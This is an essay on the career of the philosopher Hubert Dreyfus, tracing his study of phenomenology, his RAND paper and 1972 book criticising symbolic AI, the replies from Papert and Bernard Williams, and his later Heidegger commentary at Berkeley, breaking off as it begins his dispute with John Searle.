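# Hubert Dreyfus: The Career of a Phenomenologist and Critic of Artificial Intelligence

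## Education at Harvard and in Europe, 1947–1964

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who taught at the University of California, Berkeley, for almost fifty years. He explained Martin Heidegger, Maurice Merleau-Ponty and other modern European philosophers to English-speaking readers, and from the 1960s he used their ideas to argue that research on artificial intelligence rested on a mistaken view of the mind. *Hubert L. Dreyfus*, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' entry for his election in 2001, credits him with that challenge and with building "solid bridges" between analytic philosophy, the logic-centred tradition dominant in English-speaking departments, and the mainly French and German continental tradition.

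### From physics to philosophy

Dreyfus came to Harvard from Terre Haute, Indiana, in the fall of 1947. His success on the high school debating team had helped him get in, according to Times Higher Education's *Hubert Dreyfus, 1929-2017* (2017), and he intended to major in physics. In 1950 he "wandered in" to a course on the theory of knowledge, according to John Schwenkler's *A Life of Being-in-the-World* in First Things. The teacher, C. I. Lewis, was a logician and a pragmatist, meaning roughly that he judged concepts by how well they help us deal with experience. Dreyfus changed his major to philosophy.

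Dreyfus's undergraduate thesis, on causality and quantum theory, was still partly about physics. Its main examiner was W. V. O. Quine, the logician who became one of the most influential American philosophers of the century. In the Harvard Philosophy Department's *In Memoriam* (2017), Sean Kelly, a student of Dreyfus's and later his co-author, names Quine as the supervisor and adds that Dreyfus did not remember the supervision as strenuous. Quine may well have been both examiner and supervisor. Dreyfus received his BA with highest honors in 1951, his MA in 1952 and his PhD in 1964.

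Some obituaries get Dreyfus's dates wrong. Times Higher Education puts him at Harvard from 1951 to 1964, but he finished his first degree in 1951 and spent much of the later period in Europe or teaching elsewhere. Prospect's *Hubert L Dreyfus (1927-2017)* (2017) gives a birth year in its headline that is two years too early, although the article correctly gives his age at death as 87.

As a graduate student Dreyfus left the philosophy of science for phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience. Edmund Husserl (1859–1938) founded it, and Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty changed it. Accounts differ slightly on who led Dreyfus to it. Hans Sluga, a Berkeley colleague, writes in the University of California Academic Senate's *In Memoriam* that Morton White, another Harvard pragmatist, helped him to "an unexpected passion" for Heidegger. Schwenkler mentions a group of fellow graduate students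 who read Heidegger's *Being and Time* and Merleau-Ponty's *Phenomenology of Perception* together, and regular dinners with Aron Gurwitsch, a Lithuanian-born phenomenologist who had studied with Husserl. These accounts are compatible, but Sluga also draws a conclusion from his. He thinks Dreyfus probably read Heidegger as above all a philosopher of practice because of where and how he first encountered him. That seems plausible, given that Lewis was a pragmatist too.

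### What Husserl, Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty held

All three are easiest to understand in contrast to the view Dreyfus spent his career attacking, which he associated with René Descartes. On this view, the mind contains representations of the world, which may or may not be accurate. To act intelligently is to consult these representations, weigh the options and decide on the steps, which the body then carries out.

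Husserl's main subject was intentionality, the fact that experience is directed at something, as when a person sees a cup or a tree. Dagfinn Føllesdal, a Norwegian philosopher who knew Dreyfus at Harvard, explains in Filosofisk supplement's *An Interview with Dagfinn Føllesdal* that this sounds unilluminating until one asks what the directedness consists in. A person at a table sees only one side of a cup, but she takes it to have a back and an inside because she anticipates what she would find if she turned it round or picked it up. Some of these anticipations may turn out wrong, and then she revises them or concludes that there was no cup. She can never exhaust them, since every object has more to it than anyone has noticed. Husserl called objects "transcendent" for this reason. He used the similar word "transcendental" for the activity by which consciousness structures our experience into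 an experience of objects, mostly without our being aware of it. For Husserl, phenomenology was the study of this activity.

Føllesdal also compared the content of an experience with what the logician Gottlob Frege called the sense of an expression. "The morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same planet in different ways, and these ways of referring are their senses. On this reading, Husserl thought that something similar directs every experience to its object, whether or not the experience involves language. A reader might see this view as Cartesian because it connects a subject to an object through a structure on the subject's side.

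Heidegger, who had been Husserl's assistant, thought that an analysis of this kind starts too late. It begins with somebody looking at a thing, but most of the time people are busy using things. In his example, a carpenter who is working well pays no attention to her hammer. If she attends to anything, it is the joint she is making. Heidegger called things as we meet them in use "ready-to-hand". If she stops and looks at the hammer, she finds an object of a certain shape and size that moves according to causal laws. Heidegger called things met in this way "present-at-hand".

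Heidegger held that we first meet a hammer as something to hammer with, and get to the bare object, with its shape and size, only by stepping back from the work. The traditional account reverses this order, starting with a lump of metal on a stick to which a mind then assigns a function. Heidegger hyphenated "being-in-the-world" to make the same point about people. At this level, Schwenkler explains, there is only someone already involved with things that matter to what she is doing, with no division between subject and objects.

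People often step back because something has gone wrong. In a 1995 conversation with Shields, Dorn and colleagues, published in *Becoming Skilled in Doing What's Appropriate* (1996), Dreyfus gave the example of streets and sidewalks. Most people took their layout for granted until enough people in wheelchairs, or pushing strollers, became frustrated and called attention to it. Only after this breakdown could anyone look back and see that the layout had followed something like a rule. Dreyfus called this "the Heidegger/Dewey way of looking at it". John Dewey was an American pragmatist, so the remark gives some support to Sluga's guess about the source of Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger.

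Dreyfus took from all this a distinction between two kinds of knowledge. Knowing that something is the case is knowledge of facts, which people can normally state. Know-how is practical skill in dealing with things and people, and those who have it often cannot say what they know. One of his favorite examples was the elevator. Passengers who feel that something is off shift around until they are standing at a comfortable distance from one another, but none of them could tell you what the distance is. He told Shields and colleagues about another example he had just read, that you cannot get off the telephone without saying "OK" at least twice. He thought this was absolutely right, and that people pick it up without anyone ever having made it a rule.

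One might object that there is a rule here, because somebody has just written it down. Dreyfus replied that nobody follows such rules on purpose, and that only researchers who study conversation formulate them. A rule can describe what people do even if they don't consult it. This is a good reply if the question is what it is like to talk on the telephone. But it does not rule out that something in the brain applies the rule unconsciously, and that possibility became a serious matter once he was arguing with computer scientists.

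Sluga summarizes the central idea of Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger as "knowing how comes before knowing that". The claim is that stating facts depends on a practical grip on the world that the facts do not supply, not just that infants grasp things before they can state any facts. This is a much stronger thesis than the observation that people have skills they cannot describe, which a follower of Descartes could accept.

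Heidegger said little about the body in *Being and Time*, but Merleau-Ponty wrote about it at length and held that bodily skills shape what a person perceives. Føllesdal gives the example of a good craftsman, who can make distinctions among materials that mean nothing to anyone outside the craft. For Merleau-Ponty, the craftsman's skill changes what he sees, whereas a Cartesian would say that he sees what everyone sees and knows more about it. A practiced joiner sees where a board is going to split, while the rest of us see only a board and would have to work out the rest. Dreyfus concluded that an account of human understanding has to give the body priority over the mind.

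### Fellowships in Europe and teaching at Brandeis

Dreyfus went to Europe to study these philosophers where they worked. A Harvard traveling fellowship took him to Freiburg, Heidegger's university, in 1953–54. In 1955 he was a visiting student at Oxford, where he met Charles Taylor, a young Canadian philosopher who shared his interest in Merleau-Ponty and remained a friend and collaborator for the rest of his life. A Fulbright grant paid for a year in 1956–57 at Louvain, the Belgian university that houses Husserl's manuscripts. In 1959–60 he held a French government grant at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris.

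Dreyfus also met Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and the French existentialist Jean-Paul Sartre, and he told Kelly that his conversations with all three were disappointing. Merleau-Ponty insisted on academic gossip. He would not discuss his early work, because he had moved so far beyond it, or his current work, because it was not ready. We have only Dreyfus's side of these conversations.

Dreyfus described his visit to Heidegger to the philosopher Bryan Magee on BBC television in 1987. Heidegger had a German translation of Sartre's *Being and Nothingness* on his desk. Dreyfus asked whether he was reading Sartre, and Heidegger answered, "How can I even begin to read this muck?" Dreyfus thought this strong but accurate. He called Sartre's book "a brilliant misunderstanding" of *Being and Time*. In his view, Sartre had taken over Heidegger's themes, such as death and anxiety, but had made the individual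 conscious subject the starting point again, which was what Heidegger was trying to get rid of.

The books had persuaded him, and he returned to the United States determined to write a dissertation on phenomenology. From 1957 to 1959, still without a doctorate, he was an instructor in philosophy at Brandeis University, near Boston, and in 1960 he began teaching at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In these years he taught Homer, Aeschylus and Dante as well as philosophy. His courses also covered *Being and Time*, which had no English version in print until 1962, so he used what Kelly calls a "clandestine translation" that he had made with students and friends. His first publication, in 1957, was an article on *Don Quixote* written with James Broderick.

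### The dissertation

Harvard awarded Dreyfus his doctorate in 1964, twelve years after he became a candidate, for *Husserl's Phenomenology of Perception*. Kelly thinks the topic was strange enough in the Harvard department of the 1950s to explain the delay by itself, but he also points out that Dreyfus taught full-time for six of those years.

Philosophers at Harvard were mostly occupied with logic, language and science, and most English-speaking philosophers knew little about the work of their French and German colleagues. When French and English philosophers met at Royaumont, outside Paris, in 1958, they were so far apart that Charles Taylor called the meeting a dialogue of the deaf.

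This situation was fairly recent. Strassfeld (2019), in *Husserl at Harvard*, counts at least seven Harvard students who had studied with Husserl by 1925, the first in 1902, and argues that the university had been particularly receptive to his ideas. Winthrop Bell taught a course on the phenomenological movement there in 1927. In the 1930s the work of Bertrand Russell, G. E. Moore and Ludwig Wittgenstein began to dominate, and Husserl came to look like part of a separate, foreign tradition. The usual explanation is that phenomenology was too obscure for American philosophers, or irrelevant to their concerns. Strassfeld, in *Inventing Philosophy's Other*, a history of the movement in the United States with Dreyfus among its main figures, rejects this and attributes phenomenology's exclusion to the everyday workings of institutions. Dreyfus's case partly supports him. A department without specialists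 in a subject will struggle to train any, and Føllesdal says that by the time Dreyfus submitted his thesis, Føllesdal was the only teacher at Harvard who knew anything about Husserl. However, Harvard did pay for Dreyfus's year in Freiburg.

Biographies often list Føllesdal as Dreyfus's supervisor, as Closer to Truth's *Hubert Dreyfus* does. Føllesdal denied it: "He calls himself my student, but he was not really my student." By his account, they were friends who talked a great deal about Husserl, Dreyfus attended his courses on Husserl and Heidegger, and the university put him on the thesis committee because there was no one else. The dates support his account. Føllesdal was still writing his own thesis around 1960, when Dreyfus had already been to Freiburg, Louvain and Paris, so those courses cannot have drawn Dreyfus to phenomenology. Kelly names no supervisor for the doctorate.

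Dreyfus and Føllesdal also disagreed about Husserl. Dreyfus saw him as a kind of Cartesian and credited later philosophers with the emphasis on practice and the body. Føllesdal accepted nearly everything Dreyfus said about these subjects, and objected only that Husserl had already said it. He pointed to the second and third volumes of Husserl's *Ideas*, which came out after Husserl's death and discuss the body in great detail. Merleau-Ponty had studied them in manuscript at Louvain, and Føllesdal thought he was developing ideas he had found in them.

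Føllesdal is clearly right that Husserl wrote about the body and practical skill, which counts against any simple story in which Husserl studied only the mind and his successors discovered the body. But he allows that Husserl emphasized practical skill less. He also describes it as leaving a sediment in the way we "constitute" the world, meaning the way consciousness structures it. A defender of Dreyfus could reply that this still puts consciousness first, while Heidegger put practical involvement first. Even if Føllesdal is right about all of it, he refutes only Dreyfus's claim about who thought of the idea, not the idea itself, which if anything gains a supporter.

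In the year he received his doctorate, Dreyfus and his first wife, Patricia Allen Dreyfus, published an English translation of Merleau-Ponty's *Sense and Non-Sense*, a book of essays from the 1940s on painting, film, philosophy and politics. Merleau-Ponty, who died in 1961, had refused to talk about his early work, which included these essays, when he met Dreyfus.

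## MIT, RAND and the first critique of AI, 1960–1972

Dreyfus came to artificial intelligence through his students. In the early 1960s Marvin Minsky led one of the main AI research groups at MIT, and some of its students also took Dreyfus's course on Heidegger. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), Dreyfus recalled them telling him that philosophers had sat in their armchairs for over two thousand years and still did not understand intelligence, and that the AI Lab was succeeding where philosophers had failed.

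Dreyfus's brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization in Santa Monica, California. According to Philip Brey (2001), in *Hubert Dreyfus: Humans Versus Computers*, the brothers began to discuss what computers did, and through this contact RAND hired Hubert to assess the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI. Dreyfus later dated the invitation to 1963. He gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964, and the paper based on it is dated December 1965. Brey says Dreyfus wrote the paper in 1964, but Dreyfus mentions in it that a 1967 deadline is only two years away, so he was evidently still working on it in 1965.

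At RAND, Dreyfus was surprised to find that Newell and Simon were still relying on philosophy. Without realizing it, they had adopted Hobbes's claim that reasoning is calculating, Descartes's mental representations and Leibniz's hope of a language that could express all knowledge. Dreyfus thought Heidegger and Merleau-Ponty had already shown what was wrong with these ideas, so he expected the research to run into trouble.

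### The case for symbolic AI

Newell, Simon and Minsky shared an approach usually called symbolic AI. On this view, intelligence consists of taking in information, processing it and responding. The system holds the information in symbols, which stand for things without resembling them, as the word "dog" stands for dogs. It processes each symbol by rules that depend only on the symbol's form, so a computer can handle "dog" correctly without knowing what a dog is. Newell and Simon also wanted their programs to go through the same steps as a human thinker, but Brey explains that Minsky didn't claim this for his.

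There were good reasons to take this seriously. A digital computer can carry out any process that can be stated as exact rules for handling discrete symbols, and Dreyfus never disputed this. If thinking is such a process, the right program will think. The early programs also worked. The Logic Theorist, which Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw, proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. It used heuristics, rules of thumb that save a program from trying every possibility. Two years later the same group's General Problem Solver could solve puzzles such as getting missionaries and cannibals across a river. Arthur Samuel's checkers program beat a former Connecticut champion.

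In 1957 Simon announced that there were already "machines that think, that learn and that create". He predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics valued. He also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them. In *Computers and Thought*, their 1963 anthology of the field's papers, Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman pointed out that there was no evidence, argument or proof of a hurdle that machines could not get over.

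### *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*

Dreyfus (1965) began *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* with AI's record in four fields, and thought he saw early success followed by stagnation in nearly all of them.

In game playing, a program at Los Alamos had beaten a weak player in 1956, and Dreyfus wrote that the only improvement nine years later was that machines now played badly on a full-sized board instead of a reduced one. Newell, Shaw and Simon's own chess program lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. In problem solving, Newell had admitted in 1962 that most of the difficulties in organizing such programs remained unsolved. Dreyfus also pointed out that a program by the logician Hao Wang had proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in under five minutes without any heuristics, which undermines the Logic Theorist as evidence for heuristics. In translation, five government agencies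 had spent about $16 million, and two leading researchers, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Anthony Oettinger, had given up hope of fully automatic, high-quality translation. Pattern recognition had no easy early success. Programs could read hand-printed letters, but mostly by looking for features that a programmer had picked out.

Feigenbaum and Feldman defined progress as movement toward the ultimate goal. Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree had made progress toward the moon. Bar-Hillel used the term "first-step fallacy" for the underlying mistake of treating an early success as proof that the method will reach the ultimate goal.

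Dreyfus thought the four fields had got stuck because people solve such problems with abilities that digital programs lack. He named three.

Fringe consciousness is awareness of things one is not attending to. Simon had quoted a chess player thinking aloud, who began, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended". The player then worked through moves one by one, as a program would. But how did he notice the undefended rook? Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves thought that players consider fewer than a hundred positions per move, so he can hardly have checked everything. Dreyfus asked why, if the player had searched unconsciously, he did not go on doing so until the best move came to him, instead of switching to a slow and clumsy conscious search. This is a good question for someone who claims to simulate human thought, though it matters much less to someone who only wants a program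 that plays well.

Problem solving draws on the ability to tell the essential from the accidental. Newell, Shaw and Simon's planning program for logic problems had twelve operations. They classed eight as essential and four as inessential, and the program planned with the essential ones. Dreyfus observed that the insight lay in the sorting, and that the programmers had done it themselves before the program ran.

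Tolerance of ambiguity is the ability to make a meaning only as exact as the situation requires. "Stand near me" means one thing to a child in a crowd and another to a fellow physicist at Los Alamos, and neither needs a distance in feet. Bar-Hillel's example was "The box was in the pen", in a story about a boy looking for his toy box. Readers know that the pen is a playpen because they know roughly how big boxes and pens are. Bar-Hillel thought that giving the computer an encyclopedia would not help, because the facts people know are in a sense infinite.

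Dreyfus's case came to center on the relevance problem, which is how a system that stores a great many facts can tell which of them matter now. His example in 1965 was betting on horses. A bettor can usually rely on age, jockey and past performance, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have had a fight with the owner. A program can never finish checking every such possibility, but if it excludes them in advance, it will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race.

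Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four areas according to how much they depend on these abilities.

| Area | Example | Prospects for digital programs, according to Dreyfus |
|---|---|---|
| Associationistic: meaning and context are irrelevant | Learning nonsense syllables | Good |
| Non-formal: meaning depends on context that is not explicit | Translating a natural language | None |
| Simple formal: exact rules, and possibilities a machine can calculate | Tic-tac-toe | Good |
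| Complex formal: exact rules, but in practice too many possibilities | Chess | Slight |

Dreyfus thought AI researchers took success in the simple areas as a sign that the others would follow. He compared them to the alchemists, who got quicksilver out of what looked like dirt and then spent centuries trying to get gold out of lead. He did not claim that intelligent machines were impossible, but he thought significant progress in the difficult areas would need "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only example. Until then, he recommended that people and machines cooperate. A chess player, for example, could pick out the promising part of the board and have a machine work out the variations.

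### Defining "danger"

Dreyfus's most detailed argument that some of AI's limits are a matter of principle is about the word "danger" in chess. Feigenbaum and Feldman had remarked that programming a certain chess model would first require specifying what "check" and "danger" meant. Check is easy to define. But suppose the programmer says that a piece is in danger when an enemy piece attacks it. Then a knight defended by a pawn is in danger when a rook attacks it, although most players would gladly give up the knight to take the rook.

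So the programmer adds a clause about defenders. But the capture may uncover a check or allow a forced mate, and then the defender doesn't help. Whether an exchange is good also depends on who is ahead, who is attacking and what stage the game has reached. Each refinement brings in more of the position, and eventually the programmer must define terms like "forced mate", which Dreyfus argued requires already being able to say which pieces are in danger. The program plays crudely if the programmer cuts the definition short, and otherwise it loops and cannot play. A human player avoids this problem because she makes "danger" only as precise as the current move requires.

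Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky, answered this in an MIT memo. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, pointed out that programmers define things in terms of themselves all the time. His example was the factorial, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 up to n:

- if n = 0, the factorial is 1;
- otherwise, the factorial of n is n times the factorial of n − 1.

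To find the factorial of 3, the computer needs the factorial of 2, which requires the factorial of 1, which requires the factorial of 0, which is given. The definition refers to itself, but the computation ends because the number gets smaller each time. A chess program can likewise work out whether a piece is in danger now by checking what would be in danger a move later, and so on to some depth, where it uses a rough estimate.

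This answers the objection about the loop but not quite the other half of the dilemma, because factorials have a natural stopping place at zero and chess has none within practical reach. A program that stops after six moves has, in Dreyfus's terms, cut the definition short. How crudely it plays depends on the depth of the search, the estimate and the speed of the machine, and no argument about the meaning of "danger" can settle that. Dreyfus half admitted this when he wrote that it was not clear how complete the definition had to be for good or even mediocre chess. People also stop early and make mistakes, and Papert complained that Dreyfus kept comparing computers with an infallible human being who does not exist.

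### Papert's other replies

The memo is long and extremely rude. Papert wrote that his maiden Aunt Agatha held the same conclusions as firmly as Dreyfus and expressed them just as well. But Papert was usually right on technical points. Dreyfus had called checkers simple and chess complex partly because, he said, a checkers program can explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. With only five possible moves at each turn, that comes to about 95 trillion sequences, and a machine that examined one every microsecond would need three years for a single move.

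Dreyfus had also written as though a computer could find an item in a list only by reading the whole list. Papert replied that nobody uses a telephone directory that way. Dreyfus also argued that no word in a sentence can be definite until all the others are. Papert answered with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, yet a schoolchild can solve for both. The example shows that mutual dependence alone does not make a problem unsolvable, but not that anyone can write such equations for English.

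Papert was also right to defend Simon's honesty. Dreyfus had accused Simon of suggesting in a 1962 article that the chess prediction had almost come true, while keeping silent about his program's failures. The article was in fact about rules that help human players find mating combinations. Four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon called their own program's play "mediocre" in print, and Dreyfus knew this because he quoted it. The prediction itself still failed in 1967.

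Papert's attack on the charge of stagnation was only partly successful. He noted that Dreyfus took most of his programs from the 1963 anthology, and that relying on early work would hide any later progress. He also asked whether a program did badly because it was a computer or because it was "an ignorant computer", and Dreyfus had no good answer. But on language, where Papert admitted that ambiguity was a serious problem, his best example was Daniel Bobrow's program for algebra word problems, which coped because it could assume that every story described an equation. Dreyfus's complaint was that a person always had to decide beforehand what was relevant, as someone had done for this program.

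### The game against Mac Hack

In 1965 Dreyfus wrote, "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess". This was a fair report on the programs he discussed, although he had himself quoted a description of a 1957 IBM program's play in two games as "passable amateur". Richard Greenblatt at MIT then wrote a much stronger program, Mac Hack, and Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play it. Dreyfus lost badly, as he admitted in his 1972 book. A computing newsletter printed the game under his sentence about amateur chess, and he protested that he had been stating a fact, not making a prediction.

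His reply was fair, because a program that did not yet exist could not make a report from December 1965 false. Dreyfus lost the game after the RAND version of his paper had come out, but Papert confuses the timing by writing at one point in his memo that the paper was "in press" when Dreyfus lost.

But Dreyfus had also said that significant progress in areas like chess would have to wait for a new kind of computer, and that the boundary was probably near. Mac Hack ran on an ordinary digital computer and used heuristics to select plausible moves. Papert asked whether it counted as significant progress. If it did, Dreyfus's way of locating the boundary had failed within about two years. If it did not, because the program was not world champion, then the boundary lay beyond the play of most people, and aiming for it was hardly self-delusion. The program's respectable tournament play counted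 against Dreyfus, but his own loss to it added little, since he was no chess master.

### Tenure and departure

RAND had released the paper over Newell and Simon's objections. The title page carried a notice that the views were the author's own, but Simon still resented seeing RAND's name on it. The atmosphere was worse at MIT. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the conversation program ELIZA and disagreed with Dreyfus on many points, remembered deliberately eating lunch with him in public because nobody else in AI would.

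Accounts of how Dreyfus left MIT conflict. In the Harvard Philosophy Department's obituary, Sean Kelly writes that Dreyfus was a tenure-track assistant professor from 1960 to 1964 and still lacked tenure in 1965. Kelly says the tenure case then remained undecided, partly because the AI researchers objected, but that MIT eventually granted him tenure and he left for Berkeley soon afterwards, in 1968. According to a biographical account of Samuel Todes, a fellow phenomenologist whom Dreyfus thanked in the RAND paper, MIT dismissed both men for criticizing AI.

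Kelly's version is more likely. He knew Dreyfus well and gives a sequence of events, whereas the other account mentions the dismissal only in passing. In January 1968 Papert described Dreyfus, whom he had no reason to flatter, as an associate professor at MIT, so Dreyfus had been promoted and was still there two years after the paper. The title alone does not prove that he had tenure. Both accounts may also stem from the same quarrel, with somebody remembering a long delay as a dismissal.

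### *What Computers Can't Do*

The paper grew into a book, which Dreyfus finished at Berkeley. In the acknowledgments to *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he thanked Papert and other critics, without whom, he wrote, the book would have appeared sooner and been easier to read, "but also easier to dismiss". He seems to have acted on some of the criticism. Papert had listed researchers whom Dreyfus ignored, including Ross Quillian and Thomas Evans, and the book discusses both in a new chapter on work from 1962 to 1967.

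Dreyfus now argued that the researchers' optimism rested on four assumptions.

The biological assumption is that the brain works with on-off switches, like a digital computer. Few AI researchers still held this view by 1972, and Dreyfus had already cited physiologists who found that the junctions between nerve cells add up incoming signals by degrees.

The psychological assumption is that the mind follows formal rules for handling symbols, whether or not we notice. Dreyfus replied that the evidence was poor, since even Newell and Simon's best comparisons of a program with a person thinking aloud left steps that did not match. He also argued that even if a computer could in principle simulate the brain's physics, this would not show that the mind follows such rules, just as a chemical solution settling into equilibrium does not solve the equations that describe it.

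Someone can give up this claim and still hold the epistemological assumption, that we can state rules that reproduce intelligent behavior even if nobody follows them. Astronomers' equations similarly describe the motion of planets, which do no mathematics. The epistemological assumption matters more for AI because it is all that a researcher like Minsky needs. Dreyfus objected that applying a rule requires knowing when it applies. He argued that this knowledge must come either from another rule, which leads to an endless series of rules, or from a practical grasp of the situation that is not a rule.

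Both rest on the ontological assumption that the world consists of separate facts, each the same in every situation. If so, a programmer can list them. Dreyfus, following Heidegger, held that people meet things as "already interrelated and full of meaning", and that a fact removed from its situation loses what made it relevant.

The book also took up an argument about the body's role in intelligence, which Dreyfus had mentioned in a footnote in 1965 but declined to defend. In a chapter on the body, he wrote that thinkers who accept the psychological and epistemological assumptions have to explain intelligence without the body, because computers have none. Following Merleau-Ponty, he thought that people use bodily skill to find their way about in a situation. Oettinger, who wrote the preface, was struck that a philosopher should find computers limited "not so much by being mindless, as by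 having no body".

Bernard Williams, a Cambridge philosopher with no stake in AI research, reviewed the book in The New York Review of Books in November 1973. He thought the field's old boasts and disappointments mattered less and less to its prospects, so he focused on Dreyfus's philosophical arguments. He argued that telling the essential from the inessential is a large part of solving a problem, rather than a special human method for doing so. Saying that machines cannot do it therefore just repeats the claim that they cannot solve the problem. "Zeroing in" might instead mean a certain kind of experience, which a machine may well lack, but Dreyfus had not shown that a machine needs it. Williams also agreed with Papert that Dreyfus asked machines to be as intelligent all the time as people are some of the time.

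A letter from the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (1973) welcomed the review because AI workers seemed "unable or unwilling" to mount a defense. Papert had written one, but he had marked it as a draft not for distribution.

Dreyfus's answer appeared in The New York Review of Books in June 1974. He denied that he had offered a proof of impossibility, and Williams apologized for suggesting that he had. Dreyfus said he had found that programs succeed where someone can specify the relevant facts in advance and fail where anything might matter. In checkers, for example, the color and position of the pieces matter, but their temperature never does. Terry Winograd had recently written a program that could converse about a display of toy blocks, while Eugene Charniak, also at MIT, had not managed to make a program understand a single episode of a children's story, because the story involved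 owning, giving and wanting. Dreyfus could also cite the British mathematician James Lighthill, whose official survey of the field had concluded that a general-purpose program seemed "as remote as ever".

This is a better argument than anything in the table of four areas, and the relevance problem survives most of Papert's and Williams's objections. But it supports a weaker conclusion than Dreyfus sometimes drew. He went on to say that intelligence cannot be divided into parts, so a program with knowledge of blocks but none of desire has no intelligence at all. Williams replied by raising the case of animals, which Dreyfus had hardly discussed and which act intelligently without any of the human culture he said a machine would need.

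## Berkeley and the interpretation of European philosophy, 1968–2017

Berkeley hired Dreyfus in 1968 as an associate professor, the rank he had held at MIT since July 1967 (Wiesner 1967). He became a full professor in 1972, the year *What Computers Can't Do* came out. He formally retired in 1994 but kept teaching until December 2016. He died of cancer on April 22, 2017.

Retirement seems to have made little difference to Dreyfus. Hans Sluga, whose office was across the hall, writes in the University of California Academic Senate's memorial that they competed in those years to be first into the building. Dreyfus usually won, even when Sluga got there at seven. He often knocked on Sluga's door with a difficult passage of German, usually Heidegger's. His commentary on Heidegger, his debate with the philosopher John McDowell and his books with Sean Kelly and Charles Taylor all date from after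 he turned sixty.

### *Being-in-the-World*

In *Being and Time* (1927), Heidegger asked what it means for anything to be. He approached this question through the human being, the one kind of entity that can ask it, which he called "Dasein". Division One describes everyday life. Division Two deals with death, time and what it takes to live authentically, and is even more obscure. Dreyfus's *Being-in-the-World* (1991), which grew out of his lectures, is a commentary on Division One, apart from an appendix.

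Dreyfus's central claim is that explicit thought depends on skillful coping, his name for acting well in a situation without deliberating or following rules. Heidegger's carpenter relies on her hammer, nails, boards, a bench and some sense of what the finished table is for, all without thinking about them. If the hammer is too heavy, she may stop and say so, and then she has an explicit thought. But a hammer can only be too heavy for some job, so she could not have had this thought without already knowing how to do the work. Brinkmann explains in *On the Road with Heidegger* that Dreyfus thought the detached, rule-based understanding of science derives from this practical kind, and used the point to argue against rule-based ethics as well as AI.

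Brinkmann was reviewing the Festschrift, two volumes of essays in Dreyfus's honor that Mark Wrathall and Jeff Malpas edited in 2000. Dreyfus answered most of the contributors, especially those who disagreed with him. One of them, Joseph Rouse, thought Dreyfus had not gone far enough. Rouse argued that stating a rule is itself something people do more or less skillfully, so there is no reason to treat it as a separate level above coping. Dreyfus replied that people also have skills for taking things out of their situation and considering them on their own, and that we cannot understand these skills if we call everything coping. This is a reasonable answer, but it makes his contrast between coping and explicit thought less sharp than it first looked, because explicit thought is now also a skill, though an unusual one.

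Brinkmann's only serious criticism of the commentary is that Dreyfus believed Division One could stand without Division Two. In Division One, Heidegger says that people mostly do what "one" does, such as using a hammer for nails or standing at the proper distance in an elevator. He called the anonymous authority of these social norms *das Man*. It makes coping with other people possible, but in Division Two Heidegger adds that a person who lives entirely by it is not really living her own life, and that facing her own death can bring her to see this. Someone who stopped at Division One might conclude that fitting smoothly into shared practices is enough for living well. Dreyfus came to agree that he had to address Division Two and promised to do so in a revised edition, which seems never to have appeared.

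### "Dreydegger"

Closer to Truth notes that critics called the Heidegger of Dreyfus's books and lectures "Dreydegger", meaning that he was at least as much Dreyfus as Heidegger. Sluga admired the commentary and thought it original, and he saw American pragmatism and Ludwig Wittgenstein in it. In the Festschrift, William Blattner pointed out that Heidegger and the pragmatist John Dewey both put practice first but disagreed about truth. Dewey thought truth is what proves useful in solving problems, while Heidegger thought it is the way a world opens up to people who are already engaged with it. Blattner was criticizing Richard Rorty's reading of Heidegger, not Dreyfus's, but this disagreement limits any comparison between Heidegger and the American pragmatists.

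A defender can say that the nickname has no bearing on whether Dreyfus's claims are true, including the claim that coping underlies thought. The nickname matters more to people who want to know what Heidegger thought, because so many of them learned it from Dreyfus. Kelly, Dreyfus's student and co-author, says in an obituary written for the Harvard Philosophy Department that whatever access English-speaking philosophers have to Heidegger, Merleau-Ponty and Michel Foucault comes through Dreyfus's interpretation. This is surely too strong, but Rorty said much the same about his own education.

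Sluga had two further reservations. The first was about Heidegger's later work, which turned to the history of how the West has understood being, starting with the Greek thinkers before Socrates. Sluga says this work did not particularly attract Dreyfus, who cared about problems rather than history. That description fits the commentary better than the last decade of Dreyfus's career, when he taught and wrote about how people's sense of the sacred had changed since Homer.

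The other reservation is about politics. Heidegger joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and served as rector of Freiburg University under the new regime. Dreyfus thought he could cleanly separate Heidegger's philosophical insights from his political mistakes, but Sluga doubted it. Readers who suspect a connection usually look at Division Two, where Heidegger writes about resoluteness and the destiny of a people, or at the later writings on history. Dreyfus's commentary mostly leaves these aside, and it is hard to find anything fascist in a claim he did take up, that we use hammers before we study them. He could probably separate what he took from Heidegger from the politics, but partly because he had left out the passages that raise the most suspicion. Sluga adds that ethics and political philosophy lay outside Dreyfus's range. This is a little unfair, since Dreyfus co-wrote *Disclosing New Worlds*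 (1997), a book on entrepreneurship, democratic action and solidarity, with Charles Spinosa and Fernando Flores.

### The argument with John Searle

Dreyfus's longest-running opponent at Berkeley was John Searle, an analytic philosopher of language and mind. Dreyfus sometimes said he played Heidegger to Searle's Husserl. In *Intentionality* (1983), Searle held that when someone acts intentionally, a mental state represents her goal and causes her body to move. He also held that she experiences her action as causing the movement, and that she knows what she is doing without having to observe herself.

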